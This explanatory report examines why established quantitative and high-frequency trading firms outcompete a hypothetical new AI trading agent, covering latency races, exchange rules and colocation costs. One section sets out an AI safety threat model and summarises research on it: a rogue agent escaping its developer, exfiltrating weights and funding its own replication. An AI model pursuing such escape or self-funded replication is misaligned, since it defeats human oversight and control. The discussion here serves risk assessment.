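# Structural advantages of established quantitative and high-frequency trading firms over new entrants

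## Who are the established firms, and what would a newcomer agent have?

Quantitative trading firms use computers to buy and sell shares, bonds, options and other assets at prices based on their own statistical models. High-frequency trading (HFT) is the branch that depends on very fast reactions and holds positions briefly, often for less than a second. A handful of these firms now earn more from trading than most investment banks do. They have fast connections to the exchanges, low fees, data that outsiders cannot see and, increasingly, AI systems of their own.

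How far do those advantages shut out an autonomous AI agent that is new to trading? Such an agent is a program, built on a language model, that plans and places trades without a person approving each one. The agent considered here has a modest model, a rented server and the kind of brokerage account anyone can open. A single trade illustrates the disadvantages it faces.

### How a trade works

For each share, an exchange keeps a list of the offers to buy and the offers to sell, called the order book. A very small one might look like this:

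| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to sell | $100.03 | 300 |
| Offer to sell | $100.02 | 100 |
| Offer to buy | $100.00 | 100 |
| Offer to buy | $99.99 | 400 |

The bid is the highest price anyone will pay, here $100.00, and the ask is the lowest price anyone will accept, here $100.02. The two-cent gap between them is the spread. Prices in this book move in steps of one cent, called the tick. Traders measure amounts this small in basis points (bp), or hundredths of one per cent. One cent on a $100 share is 1 bp, so the spread here is 2 bp.

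Suppose one firm posted both the bid at $100.00 and the ask at $100.02. That firm is a market maker. A trader who buys the 100 shares on offer at $100.02 rather than wait is a taker. If another taker then sells 100 shares to the market maker at $100.00, the market maker holds nothing and is $2 better off. The two takers have paid that $2 between them to trade at once.

The market maker can lose money when there is news. Suppose an announcement lifts the value of the share to $100.10, and a taker reacts before the market maker can cancel its old offer. The taker buys 100 shares at $100.02, and the market maker loses $8, as much as it earns from four quiet round trips. Adverse selection is the loss a trader suffers when the other side of the trade is faster or better informed. Market makers have to set the spread wide enough to cover these losses, and the same risk is why firms compete on speed.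 A newcomer would pay the spread on every round trip as a taker, and if it acted as a market maker, its offers would tend to fill just when their prices were wrong.

Alpha is the return beyond what an account's exposure to the market and to common styles, such as favoring small companies or recent winners, would have earned. If an account gains 12% in a year when those exposures alone would have earned 10%, its alpha is two percentage points. Almost any account makes money in a strong market, so profit alone is weak evidence that a trader has found a source of alpha.

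### The firms and their size

"Established firm" here means a quantitative or high-frequency trading firm that already operates at scale. The reporting is mostly about three such firms. In April 2026, Reuters reported 2025 net trading revenue of $39.6 billion for Jane Street, about $12.3 billion for Hudson River Trading and about $12.2 billion for Citadel Securities (Sen, 2026). JPMorgan Chase, the most successful bank at trading, made $35.8 billion. Net trading revenue is roughly what a firm gains on its trades before it pays for staff, technology and other running costs.

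The three companies are private, and the figures come from unnamed people who know the results and, for some of Jane Street's figures, from documents that Reuters saw. The figures are not audited public accounts, but they are probably about right, since different outlets have arrived at the same totals.

| Firm | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6bn | $16.1bn | – | loss of about $15bn in July |
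| Hudson River Trading | about $12.3bn | $6.4bn | $11.4bn | – |
| Citadel Securities | about $12.2bn | about $4.5bn (by subtraction) | $7.3bn | over $3.4bn |

Jane Street's line needs the most care because the firm counts gains on long-term investments in its trading revenue, and it owns stakes in private companies, including the AI developer Anthropic. With 3,500 employees, it made more than $11 million of revenue per head in 2025. Its profit for the first quarter of 2026 was $10.3 billion, according to a second Reuters report, published in May (Sen, 2026). Of the $39.6 billion total for 2025, $15.5 billion came in the last three months, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026), when the soaring value of those stakes was lifting profits. None of the reports gives a breakdown, so nobody outside the firm can say how much of the 2025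 total a competitor in trading could have taken, even in principle.

In July 2026 the same appetite for long-term risk led to a large loss. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Lost $15 Billion in Its First Down Month* (2026) traced part of the loss to an investment in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on AI, and part to wrong bets on Asian shares. Jane Street had still made more than $40 billion for the year by the middle of August. Turner Batty, a partner, told colleagues in an internal note that the firm's short-horizon trading seemed "more profitable than ever". The firm was preparing to sell $14.6 billion of bonds at the time, which is a reason to discount his optimism a little. Still, he was right to separate short-horizon trading from long-term investments, because a collapse in the value of AI investments is very little evidence of whether Jane Street's fast trading has become easier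 to compete with.

Hudson River Trading is smaller, with a little over 1,000 staff, and is the only one of the three for which the reports give a figure for trading capital. It had roughly $20 billion at the end of March 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading reports record Q1 revenue* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Its profit for that quarter was around $4.2 billion, or about 21% of that capital. Net profit for April to June was higher, at $7.4 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. These profits relative to capital do not show the return on a typical trade, because a trading firm can hold positions much larger than its capital, and these were record quarters in very turbulent markets.

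Ken Griffin founded Citadel Securities, a market-making company separate from his hedge fund, Citadel. It earned about $6.5 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026). Its net income for the second quarter of 2026 was $3.3 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue* (2026). Revenue was lower in the third quarter but still 29% higher than a year earlier, bringing the total for the first nine months to more than $15 billion, according to the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報's *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026). The same article puts the firm's share of American retail share trading at more than a third. Citadel Securities does much of this as a wholesaler, a firm that fills retail brokers' orders itself instead of sending them to an exchange,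 so there is a fair chance that it would be the seller when a newcomer agent in the United States buys shares.

Analysts at Crisil Coalition Greenwich, cited in Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026), put the 2025 revenue of all non-bank trading firms at $114 billion, up 45% in a year, compared with $260.7 billion for the banks. If the two sets of figures use the same definitions, the three firms above account for a little over half of the non-bank total. Crisil's analysts were unsure whether revenue will stay at this level or is at the peak of a cycle. Their doubt seems justified, because volatile markets bring these firms more trades and wider spreads, and 2025 and 2026 brought war in the Middle East and violent swings in AI shares.

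### What the firms do for the money

Market making and high-frequency trading (HFT) are different activities, though writers often treat them as one. Market making means posting offers to buy and to sell and earning the difference, while HFT is defined by reaction time. A firm can make markets slowly, as in corporate bonds, and it can trade at high frequency purely as a taker, by hitting stale quotes, which are displayed offers whose prices no longer reflect public information.

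Sen describes medium-frequency trading as machine-assisted trading that holds positions for several minutes to days, and he credits it with part of Jane Street's record first quarter. At these horizons a few millionths of a second hardly matter, and profit depends on predicting where a price will go. Hudson River Trading, which began as a high-frequency firm, has also added strategies with longer horizons. Jane Street has a unit that holds positions for weeks and months, much as a hedge fund would.

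The industry's revenue does not come from speed alone. Crisil attributes $30.2 billion of the 2025 total to market making and $84.3 billion to proprietary trading and investment, where a firm risks its own capital in the hope of a gain. The second figure grew by almost 60% in a year and includes some of the gains on private stakes, so it overstates what the firms earn by prediction.

A language model that takes ten seconds to reach a decision cannot compete for trades decided in microseconds, but the delay does not matter for a position held for days. However, the established firms make these slower trades too. Jane Street trades directly on more than 200 venues and has spent 25 years building its pricing tools. It also has no outside investors who might withdraw their money after a bad month, so it can hold a position through losses until the bet succeeds or fails. A firm that can lose $15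 billion in July and carry on trading in August has an advantage that does not depend on latency, the delay between a market event and the arrival of a trader's order at the exchange.

### Where the question comes from

Whether an AI agent could trade at a profit matters to AI safety researchers. An agent may have no owner because it escaped its developer's control or because someone deliberately released it. Such an agent has to pay for computing or steal it. If it can earn more than it spends, it can keep running and perhaps pay for more copies of itself.

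Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes set out this scenario in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), a post for METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. They found no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying to a large scale. Their main example of revenue was business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a supplier or senior manager and persuades a company to redirect a payment. They estimated that rogue agents with 5% of that market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR's later testing has mostly measured how long a task an agent can complete, and has not centred on this scenario.

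The UK's AI Security Institute later tested related abilities with its benchmark *RepliBench* (2025), by Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues. The benchmark covers obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of a developer's systems, getting the copy to run on new machines, and keeping it running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on more than half the tasks in 15 of the 20 task families. Models could rent servers from cloud providers, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. Newer models are much stronger, so these results are better read as a lower bound on current abilities.

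Neither work settles whether an agent could cover its costs by trading. Trading seems attractive because it is legal, requires no reputation or physical presence, and produces results quickly and in money. An agent that sells its services has to find someone willing to hire it, whereas any funded account can be used to place an order. But a trading agent would have to compete with firms like Jane Street, while a freelance programmer can get work without outbidding the best programmers in the world for every job.

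### The newcomer agent

The newcomer agent is an autonomous AI agent that trades with a sub-frontier model, rented compute and retail market access. A sub-frontier model is weaker than the best that exist at the time, and is typically an open-weight model or a cheap commercial one. Retail access means the agent sends its orders over the internet to an ordinary broker and pays what small customers pay. Brokers normally require a verified legal identity to open an account, so the agent has to trade through an account that a person or company has opened.

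Two figures complete the description, and both are illustrative. The agent starts with $10,000 of capital and spends $10 a day on running costs, which cover the server, the calls to its model and whatever data it buys. That is $3,650 a year. To break even, the agent must therefore earn

$3,650 ÷ $10,000 = 36.5% a year,

and it must earn this after spreads, fees and every other cost of trading. Stock exchanges open on about 250 days a year, so the target comes to $14.60 for each trading day, or 14.6 bp of capital.

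An agent that made 20% a year after trading costs, which most fund managers would consider a very good return, would still finish its first year about $1,650 poorer. If the agent held the market and the market rose by 10%, it would make $1,000 and need another $2,650 from alpha, luck or taking more risk to break even.

The required return is high mainly because the account is small. Running costs grow little, if at all, with capital, so the same agent would need only 3.65% a year with $100,000, but 365% with $1,000. A small account is a separate handicap from a weak model, though the effect of one can easily be mistaken for the other. However, with no trading profit or loss, $10,000 would pay for 1,000 days of operation, giving a patient agent plenty of time to look for something that works.

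Until recently, American rules would also have restricted a newcomer agent. Brokers had to require at least $25,000 of equity from customers who frequently bought and sold the same security within a day. A rule change in June 2026 removed that minimum, according to Asianet Newsable's *BULL Stock Dips Despite Q3 Beat*. Affected customers at Webull, a retail broker, have since more than doubled their trading in options and tripled the value of their trading in shares. A $10,000 account can now trade as often as its owner likes, but it will pay the spread on each trade it makes as a taker.

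## Why does a tiny lead in speed earn money?

A firm can profit from news that everyone can see because an exchange's computer handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. When ten firms react to the same announcement at the same instant, the firm whose message arrives first trades at the old price, and the other nine are too late. The profit from being first is called latency arbitrage. It requires a very fast machine in the right place, but no opinion about where the price will go next.

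Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, describe a typical case. When the price of futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, moves sharply in Chicago, quotes become stale for closely related assets around the world, such as funds that track the index and futures on other countries' indices. Fast firms rush to trade at the stale quotes, while the market makers who posted them rush to cancel. The same can happen with a single company's shares, because American shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, and a price change on one can leave stale quotes on all the others.

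### The prize for being first

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, traced this profit to the design of exchanges. Trading is continuous, so even the smallest lead matters, and the exchange processes orders one by one, so somebody is always first. Their simple model has one stock, whose value everybody knows at every moment. Investors arrive at random to buy or sell one share each, for reasons of their own, and news occasionally makes the value jump. Several equally fast trading firms see the news at the same moment. One of them makes the market, while the others try to hit its quotes when they go stale, which traders call sniping.

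Let s be the spread and J the size of a jump. The share's value lies halfway between the bid and the ask, so the market maker earns s/2 from each investor. When the value jumps up by J, the market maker's ask is too low by J − s/2. A sniper who buys before the market maker raises the ask gains that amount, and the market maker loses it. When the value jumps down by J, the bid is too high by the same amount, and a sniper can profit by selling.

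Now suppose there are N fast firms. After each jump the market maker tries to cancel and the other N − 1 firms try to trade. Each of the N messages is equally likely to arrive first, so the market maker escapes one time in N. Let P be the number of jumps per hour multiplied by (J − s/2), which is the total at stake in an hour. The hourly profits are

market maker: (investor trades per hour) × s/2 − P × (N − 1)/N

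each sniper: P/N

A firm can switch between these roles whenever it likes. If making the market paid better, the snipers would start posting quotes and undercut one another, and if it paid worse, the market maker would give up and snipe. The two profits must therefore be equal, and when they are, N drops out:

(investor trades per hour) × s/2 = (jumps per hour) × (J − s/2)

If investors trade 90 times an hour and the price jumps by 5 cents 10 times an hour, then 90 × s/2 = 10 × (5 − s/2). This simplifies to 50s = 50, so the spread s is 1 cent. The prize P is 10 × 4.5 = 45 cents an hour for each share quoted. With five fast firms, each earns 9 cents of that.

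| Firm | From investors | From races | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast market maker | +45¢ | −36¢ | 9¢ |
| Each of the four fast snipers | 0 | +9¢ | 9¢ |
| Slow market maker, if it replaces the fast one | +45¢ | −45¢ | 0 |

A newcomer agent that tried to make markets would be in the bottom row. It would collect the same 45 cents from investors as a fast firm, but it would never cancel in time, so it would lose the whole sum to snipers and have nothing left to pay for its server. Aquilina and colleagues prove, in an extension of the model, that the spread that leaves fast firms indifferent between quoting and sniping is exactly the spread at which a slow firm breaks even on its trades.

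A slow firm cannot protect itself by quoting a wider spread. If it quotes 2 cents while a rival still quotes 1 cent, investors all trade with the rival. The slow firm then trades only when faster firms snipe its stale quotes, which happens ten times an hour and loses it 4 cents each time. It cannot profit from sniping either, because the stale quote is gone by the time its order arrives.

Competition does not remove the prize either. If a sixth fast firm joins, the spread stays at 1 cent and each firm's share falls to 7.5 cents. If instead one of the original five became reliably faster than the rest, even by a billionth of a second, it would win all ten races an hour and take the full 45 cents instead of 9. The others would have to match its speed or drop out, and once they had matched it, each firm would earn 9 cents again, minus the cost of the new equipment. Budish, Cramton and Shim call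 this an arms race and consider the spending a waste, because investors gain nothing from having public news reach prices a few microseconds (millionths of a second) sooner.

Real spreads have to cover more than losses from sniping, because market makers also lose money to traders with private information and have running costs. The model leaves these out, so its equation explains where the profit from speed comes from but not how large it is. Budish, Cramton and Shim valued one trade, between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index, at about $75 million a year, but that left open how many similar trades there were.

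### Counting the races

Races were hard to count because ordinary market data do not record the losers. Exchanges publish every order that enters the book, every cancellation and every trade. But a sniper normally sends an order that must trade at once or lapse, and if the stale quote has gone, the order lapses without entering the book. A market maker who tries to cancel too late gets an error message, which the exchange does not publish either. Anyone with only the public data can see a trade but cannot tell whether anyone else was trying to make it.

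Two of the three people behind the 2021 study worked at the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, which used its legal powers to obtain every message from the London Stock Exchange, including those that failed. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages for the 350 largest British shares over 43 trading days between August and October 2015. The exchange used a single clock to timestamp every message as it reached the network, so the data show whose message arrived first to within a microsecond.

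Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price on the same side of the book, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second to be a reaction to the first. The fastest firms needed at least 29 microseconds to respond to a message from the exchange, and the exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to send one. Two messages less than about 180 microseconds apart were therefore usually independent responses to the same news.

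"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" reports an average of 537 races a day for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, or about one per minute of trading. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, and half of all races had a margin of less than 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races the message that arrived first lost, because the time the exchange's machinery takes to pass messages along varies slightly. An order that crosses the public internet takes thousands of microseconds, so the newcomer agent has no chance of winning such a race.

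The races in a typical FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds of an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day, and about 22% of the day's trading volume changed hands in that time. The average race was worth about £2, or a little over half a tick, and nine in ten were worth less than about £7. At 537 races a day, that comes to roughly £1,000 a day for each company's shares, divided among everyone who competes for it.

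Winning a race carries some risk. In about a fifth of races, the winner was losing money one second later. That is still a far better record than most trading has. Aquilina and colleagues compare it with a remark by Doug Cifu, head of the high-frequency firm Virtu, that around 51% or 52% of his firm's trades made money.

Very few firms competed seriously. Three firms won about 55% of the races and six won 82%, and the same six accounted for 87% of the losses. This fits the model, in which equally fast firms win and lose more or less by chance and slower firms gain nothing by competing. Around the same time, the head of an American high-frequency firm told one of the researchers that seven firms were on the "lead lap" in the United States.

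In London, fast firms mostly sniped slower ones, rather than one another as in the simplest version of the model. The top six firms accounted for about 80% of the taking in races but had posted only 42% of the quotes that were taken. Takers won about 90% of races, and market makers cancelled in time in only 10%. A market maker outside the top six was therefore much more likely to lose money in a race than to make it. Races were less common in the shares of smaller companies. The next 250 shares averaged 70 races a day each, and a quarter of them had almost none.

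Ordinary investors pay for the races through the spread. Aquilina and colleagues put this cost at 0.53 bp of all trading outside races, when the average cost of crossing the market, measured as the full spread, was a little over 3 bp. They calculate that eliminating latency arbitrage would lower the cost of crossing the market by 17%. For a newcomer agent that trades its whole $10,000 once as a taker, 0.53 bp is 53 cents. The agent needs $14.60 a day to break even, so the 53 cents is a nuisance but doesn't keep it out of the market. Its lack of speed rules it out only as a market maker or a sniper.

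### How large is the prize worldwide?

Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races in the United Kingdom were worth about £60 million a year. They then extended the estimate to share trading worldwide and got around $5 billion. They thought this possible because race profits in London rose and fell with trading volume, which explained about 81% of the day-to-day variation. Allowing for volatility, the size of price swings, improved the fit only slightly.

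The global figure rests on the large assumption that other stock markets, with different rules and firms, had about as much racing for each pound traded as London did during nine weeks of 2015. Different definitions of a race produced estimates from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The central estimate for 2020, an unusually busy year, was $7 billion. The method also identifies races by their pattern, not by the news that set them off. Some of the races it counts could involve rival firms whose private forecasts happened to coincide, or two trading desks at the same firm, which the main estimate treats as competitors.

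Even so, $5 billion is only about 4% of Crisil's figure for the 2025 revenue of all non-bank trading firms. The comparison is rough, because the two figures use data a decade apart and the $5 billion estimate covers only shares, not futures, bonds, currencies or options. But unless the estimate is too low by a factor of ten, these firms make most of their money from something other than sniping shares.

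### What the industry says

Trading firms have never accepted this account of their business. In 2016 Bill Harts, who ran the Modern Markets Initiative, a lobby group for high-frequency traders, called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". The London data make that claim hard to defend for large British shares. It would be easier to defend the claim that households need not worry about latency arbitrage, which Aquilina and colleagues also make. Half a basis point will not noticeably reduce anyone's pension.

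A broader defence is that fast trading makes markets cheaper for everyone. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015), a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, gives the defenders' view that it makes markets more efficient and more liquid, so investors can trade more easily without moving the price. Trading costs did fall sharply when computers replaced people on trading floors. However, as Aquilina and colleagues point out, most of the fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were racing over microseconds. The fall is good evidence for letting computers make markets, but little evidence of the value of being ten microseconds faster than another computer.

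Firms that aren't the very fastest can probably still earn something, since some signals take more work to interpret than others, and a firm that is always second to react to S&P futures may be first to react to something more obscure. Milan Dvorak, chief executive of the trading software company Magmio, said in Global Trading's *The need for speed* (2025) that there is "a market for every latency bracket", though he has products to sell to firms in the slower brackets. Firms outside London's top six still won 18% of the races, but these were professional firms with machines far faster than anything a retail broker offers.

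Budish had been proposing a remedy for latency arbitrage for years before he helped measure it, so he was not disinterested. But the data came from the exchange itself, and Aquilina and colleagues published the study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the most selective journals in the field. The London figures deserve much more confidence than the global one.

### A dispute over a few nanoseconds

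Since 2015 the leading firms have moved from microseconds to nanoseconds, or billionths of a second. They run their simplest trading decisions on chips whose circuits they can configure for a single task. For some firms, even these chips are too slow. David Taylor, chief executive of the technology supplier Exegy, told Global Trading that the firms at the very top operate at about nine nanoseconds and are "few and stable".

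At these speeds, waiting to read a whole message from the exchange takes too long. Some firms therefore begin to send an order before they have fully processed the latest market data, and abandon it if the data do not justify a trade. This is called speculative triggering. Eurex, the largest derivatives exchange in Europe, allows it within limits. Jonas Ullmann, its chief operating officer, said that abandoned messages are in effect thrown away and never reach the trading system.

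Mosaic Finance, a high-frequency firm in Paris, alleged that some of its rivals were sending Eurex millions of malformed fragments of data every second, which the exchange's monitoring did not count. It said this gave them a lead of 3.2 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel about one metre. According to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by "corrupted" messages as HFT dispute escalates* (2025), Mosaic tried the method itself over ten sessions in April and May 2024 and found that it was first in the market for futures on the DAX, the main German share index, 28% of the time instead of 7%. From this it calculated a shortfall of €75 million a year.

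The €75 million figure deserves caution because it is an extrapolation from a short test by a firm that blamed its rivals for bringing it close to insolvency. The reports are also inconsistent about whose money it was. Global Trading describes it in one place as a loss to market participants in general and in another as revenue missing from Mosaic's own strategies. *Déjà Queue*, a post by Monica Summerville of the consultancy Celent, gives a range of €75 million to €100 million a year since 2022 for participants who kept to the rules. The jump from 7% to 28% is more interesting because, if accurate, it would mean that a lead of about the time light takes to travel a metre quadrupled a specialist firm's chance of being first, as happens in the model when one firm is slightly faster than its equals.

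Mosaic had noticed that the fastest reaction times in data from Deutsche Börse, the group that owns Eurex, had fallen from 20 nanoseconds to 2 in three years. Some were below zero, as if firms were responding to events before they happened. Stefan Schlamp, Eurex's head of quantitative analytics, attributed the negative times to factors including differences in cable length, random noise and rounding. Mosaic was not convinced, and also suggested that Eurex had a motive to tolerate the practice, since firms needed about three times as many paid connections to carry it out.

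Eurex denied all of this. It said that its checks had found no abuse, that speculative triggering was allowed if firms followed the rules, and that such trading was a minor share of the total. Vincent Akkermans, a former developer at the trading firm Optiver, was inclined to believe the exchange. He thought it would have noticed large amounts of invalid traffic, and he remembered that his colleagues knew such messages would break the rules and didn't want to send them. But he left Optiver in 2018, several years before the period in dispute.

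No court has tested the claims. Mosaic asked the administrative court in Wiesbaden to make the state supervisor in Hesse intervene. In December 2024 the court ruled that Mosaic had no standing to demand this, because under German law the supervisor acts only in the public interest, not for individual firms. Mosaic complained to the European Securities and Markets Authority in February 2025, and in January 2026 accused the Hesse supervisor of failing to oversee Eurex.

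By then Eurex had changed its rules. It already limited each 10-gigabit order line to 30,000 units of data per second and 600,000 per minute. Eurex (2025) announced in a December circular that from 20 April 2026 these limits would also apply to incomplete fragments of messages, and it forbade any attempt to get around them. Traders who spoke to Global Trading for *Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* (2025) considered this an effective ban on the practice Mosaic had complained about. A Eurex spokesman denied that it was a ban and said the change only improved monitoring.

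The circular supports part of Mosaic's complaint, the claim that some traffic had escaped the count. In it, Eurex acknowledged that it had allowed participants to send certain non-standard signals to save time and had not yet set any limit on them. The circular does not establish that anyone broke the rules in force at the time, or that the practice cost other firms anything like €75 million. In its April notice to participants, Eurex (2026) still scheduled the change for 20 April. Traders had told Global Trading that reaction times after that date would easily show whether the practice had stopped, but nobody appears to have published a before-and-after comparison.

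Global Trading reported in January 2026 that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was tougher on the practice than Eurex, and in February that the American exchange operator Cboe had joined NYSE and the Hong Kong exchange in making clear that they prohibit it. But the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) paused Cboe's proposed Rule 8.23. The rule covered many kinds of disruptive trading, and deliberately malformed data was only one of eleven examples, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Cboe had filed it in January through a fast procedure for uncontroversial changes, which does not require public comment first, as the law firm Katten explained in *SEC Hits Pause on Cboe's New Disruptive Trading Rule*.

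The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspended the rule in March and opened proceedings on whether to approve it, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change*. The Principal Traders Group, which represents trading firms, and SIFMA, a trade body for the wider securities industry, then objected that the rule was too broad and unclear and might have unintended consequences. Cboe largely stood by it, according to Katten's *Cboe Defends Proposed Disruptive Trading Rule in Response to Industry Pushback*. Much of the argument was about the rule's breadth and how Cboe had introduced it, so the suspension is weak evidence of the SEC's view of malformed data.

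### Batch auctions

Limits on message traffic restrict how firms compete on speed, but they don't change the reward for being first. To remove that reward, Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, in which exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at once at a single price.

Holding an auction every tenth of a second, instead of trading continuously, reduces the value of a tiny lead in speed in two ways. First, the lead matters less often. A market maker that is 10 microseconds slower than its fastest rival loses every race in continuous trading, but with auctions it is in danger only if news arrives in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, about once in 10,000 times. Second, when that does happen, the snipers have to outbid one another. In the worked example, a share on offer at a stale price is suddenly worth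 4.5 cents more. A sniper who bids 1 cent above the stale price loses to one who bids 2 cents above it, and so on until the auction price is close to the new value. The market maker then sells at roughly the right price even though it failed to cancel its offer in time.

The single price matters as much as the interval. Blockchains also process transactions in groups, but they generally execute the transactions in each group one at a time, and traders race there too.

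Without the 45-cent prize, competition would push the 1-cent spread in the example down to zero, since the model has no other costs for a spread to cover. Slow market makers would still earn nothing, fast ones would earn nothing either, and investors would keep all of the savings. Batch auctions would therefore make trades somewhat cheaper for a newcomer agent but wouldn't give it a new source of profit.

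Continuous trading was still the predominant design when Budish, Cramton and Shim made their proposal, and the races at Eurex still take place under it. Aquilina and colleagues observe that the firms that win races, and others who earn money from the contest, have a strong incentive to preserve the present system, which may partly explain why it persists. Exchanges sell fast connections, including co-location (space for a firm's own servers in the exchange's data centre), so an exchange that made speed worthless would lose some of its income.

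### Speed bumps and the IEX ruling

A speed bump is a less drastic remedy, and some exchanges already use one. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a long coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. Meanwhile, its software monitors other exchanges for signs of out-of-line prices and speeds up the correction of traders' quotes on IEX while the snipers' orders are still in the coil. The software is needed because the fastest firm would still arrive first if every message were delayed equally. With it, the sniper is racing the exchange and starts 350 microseconds behind, which is at least 35 times the most common winning margin in London.

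Market makers can benefit from a speed bump without being fast, which some fast firms dislike. When the Chicago Stock Exchange proposed its own speed bump in 2016, a high-speed trader objected that it would let the exchange "pick winners and losers", Business Insider reported. The objection has some merit, because a speed bump favours people who post quotes over people who trade against them. But any rule about the order in which messages count will favour somebody, and an exchange with no speed bump favours whoever has paid the most for speed.

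Citadel Securities took the same dispute to court when IEX planned to extend its system to options, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price by a fixed date. After the SEC approved the new market, IEX Options, in September 2025, Citadel Securities asked the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit to review the decision. It disputed the SEC's findings that latency arbitrage exists in options markets and that the IEX system would target it accurately. It also argued that quotes subject to such a delay should not count as "protected" under market rules, and that the system would discriminate unfairly between traders and burden competition.

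The court rejected all five arguments in 2026, according to Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel's Petition Against IEX Options* (2026), which reproduces the opening of the opinion. Another appeals court had already upheld the SEC's approval of the same technology for shares. Judge Rosenbaum wrote that investors lose more than $5 billion a year to latency arbitrage. That figure is very close to the global extrapolation from London, which covers shares and not options, and she stated it with more confidence than the estimate justifies. The judges had to decide whether the SEC had adequate grounds for its approval, which did not depend on that figure. Only trading on IEX Options can show how much it will save investors.

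## What does fast access to an exchange cost, and does it pay?

A trader can react faster by moving closer to the exchange, buying better machines and getting permission to connect directly. All three cost money, and in the race model a firm that is almost the fastest gains nothing from that spending.

### The delay at each step

Suppose a price changes on an exchange and a trader's program responds with an order to the same exchange. The price update has to reach the program, the program has to compute its response, a broker has to check the order, and the order has to travel back. The table compares the delays for three traders, in microseconds.

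| Step | Specialised chip in the exchange's building | Rented server 50 km away | Retail broker's programming interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| News reaches the program | 0.25 | 250 | 20,000 |
| Program decides | 0.01 | 20 | 20 |
| Broker checks the order | 0.1 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Order reaches the exchange | 0.25 | 250 | 20,000 |
| Total | under 1 | 540 | about 50,000 |

These figures are illustrative. The travel times in the first two columns are based on light taking about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through glass fibre. The chip's decision time is the nine nanoseconds that Exegy's chief executive gave for the top firms. The other entries are round assumptions, and a real retail broker could easily be several times faster or slower. The exchange's computer also adds a delay, which is about the same for everyone.

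The rented server is almost a hundred times faster than the retail connection, but it would win hardly any more races. It is more than 500 microseconds slower than the chip, and half of the London races had a winning margin of less than 46 microseconds.

A language model does not have to take part in each trade, where a ten-second answer would add 10,000,000 microseconds to any of these totals. An agent can write an ordinary trading program, test it on past prices and leave it running, then use the model in the evening to study the results and revise the code. The agent then reacts as fast as the program does, and a smarter model would not make it much faster. The remaining limits on its speed are distance from the exchange, hardware and the right to connect.

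### The rent

NYSE's *Connectivity Fee Schedule* (2026), last updated in March, sets the price of space in the data centre that serves the group's five American stock exchanges. A customer can rent a whole cabinet or part of one, eight slots high, and pays mainly for electrical power. The smallest options cost:

| Space and power | Set-up fee | Monthly fee | First-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a cabinet, 1 kW | $2,500 | $1,500 | $20,500 |
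| Part of a cabinet, 2 kW | $2,500 | $2,700 | $34,900 |
| Whole cabinet, 4 kW | $5,000 | $4,800 | $62,600 |

The cheapest of these would cost at least twice the newcomer agent's $10,000 in the first year. From the second year, the rent would be $18,000 a year, or $72 per trading day, on top of the $14.60 a day the agent already needs for its other running costs. At a return of 10% a year, it would need an account of $216,500 to cover both.

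The true minimum is higher, because rent buys only space and power. The agent would also need a machine for the cabinet, a network connection and market data. A customer connected to NYSE's network can reach the group's trading systems and receive various data feeds, but the provider of each feed charges separately for the data.

Large customers pay less for each unit of power. A customer who rents a single kilowatt pays $1,500 a month. For whole cabinets, the monthly rate per kilowatt falls from $1,200 for the smallest users to $900 in the band above 40 kilowatts. This discount helps a large firm, but far less than being able to spread its rent over millions of trades.

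Power can also run short. Nasdaq (2025) proposed charging for the power delivered to a cabinet instead of the power the cabinet is built to handle. When NYSE has 350 kilowatts or less left to allocate, each customer can order at most four cabinets and 32 kilowatts, and must then wait 30 days before ordering again. If power runs out, customers join a waiting list and pay a deposit of two months' charges.

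These rules are fairly favorable to small customers, so the obstacle for a newcomer is the cost. When NYSE takes orders for a large block of new power, it first fills any existing waiting list, then offers every customer up to 32 kilowatts before anyone gets more. It also reserves a bundle for customers who, together with their affiliates, use no more than 2 kilowatts. A newcomer can also rent space for its equipment in another customer's cabinet.

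### Faster news

A firm with computers in the same building as an exchange's can still lose if its information arrives late. American exchanges each sell direct feeds of their own orders and trades. They also send their best prices and their trades to a central processor, which combines the reports from all the exchanges into a consolidated feed. If the processor is 50 km from an exchange, a firm next to that exchange's computer sees a new price on the consolidated feed at least 500 microseconds after it appears on the direct feed, because the data has to travel to the processor and back.

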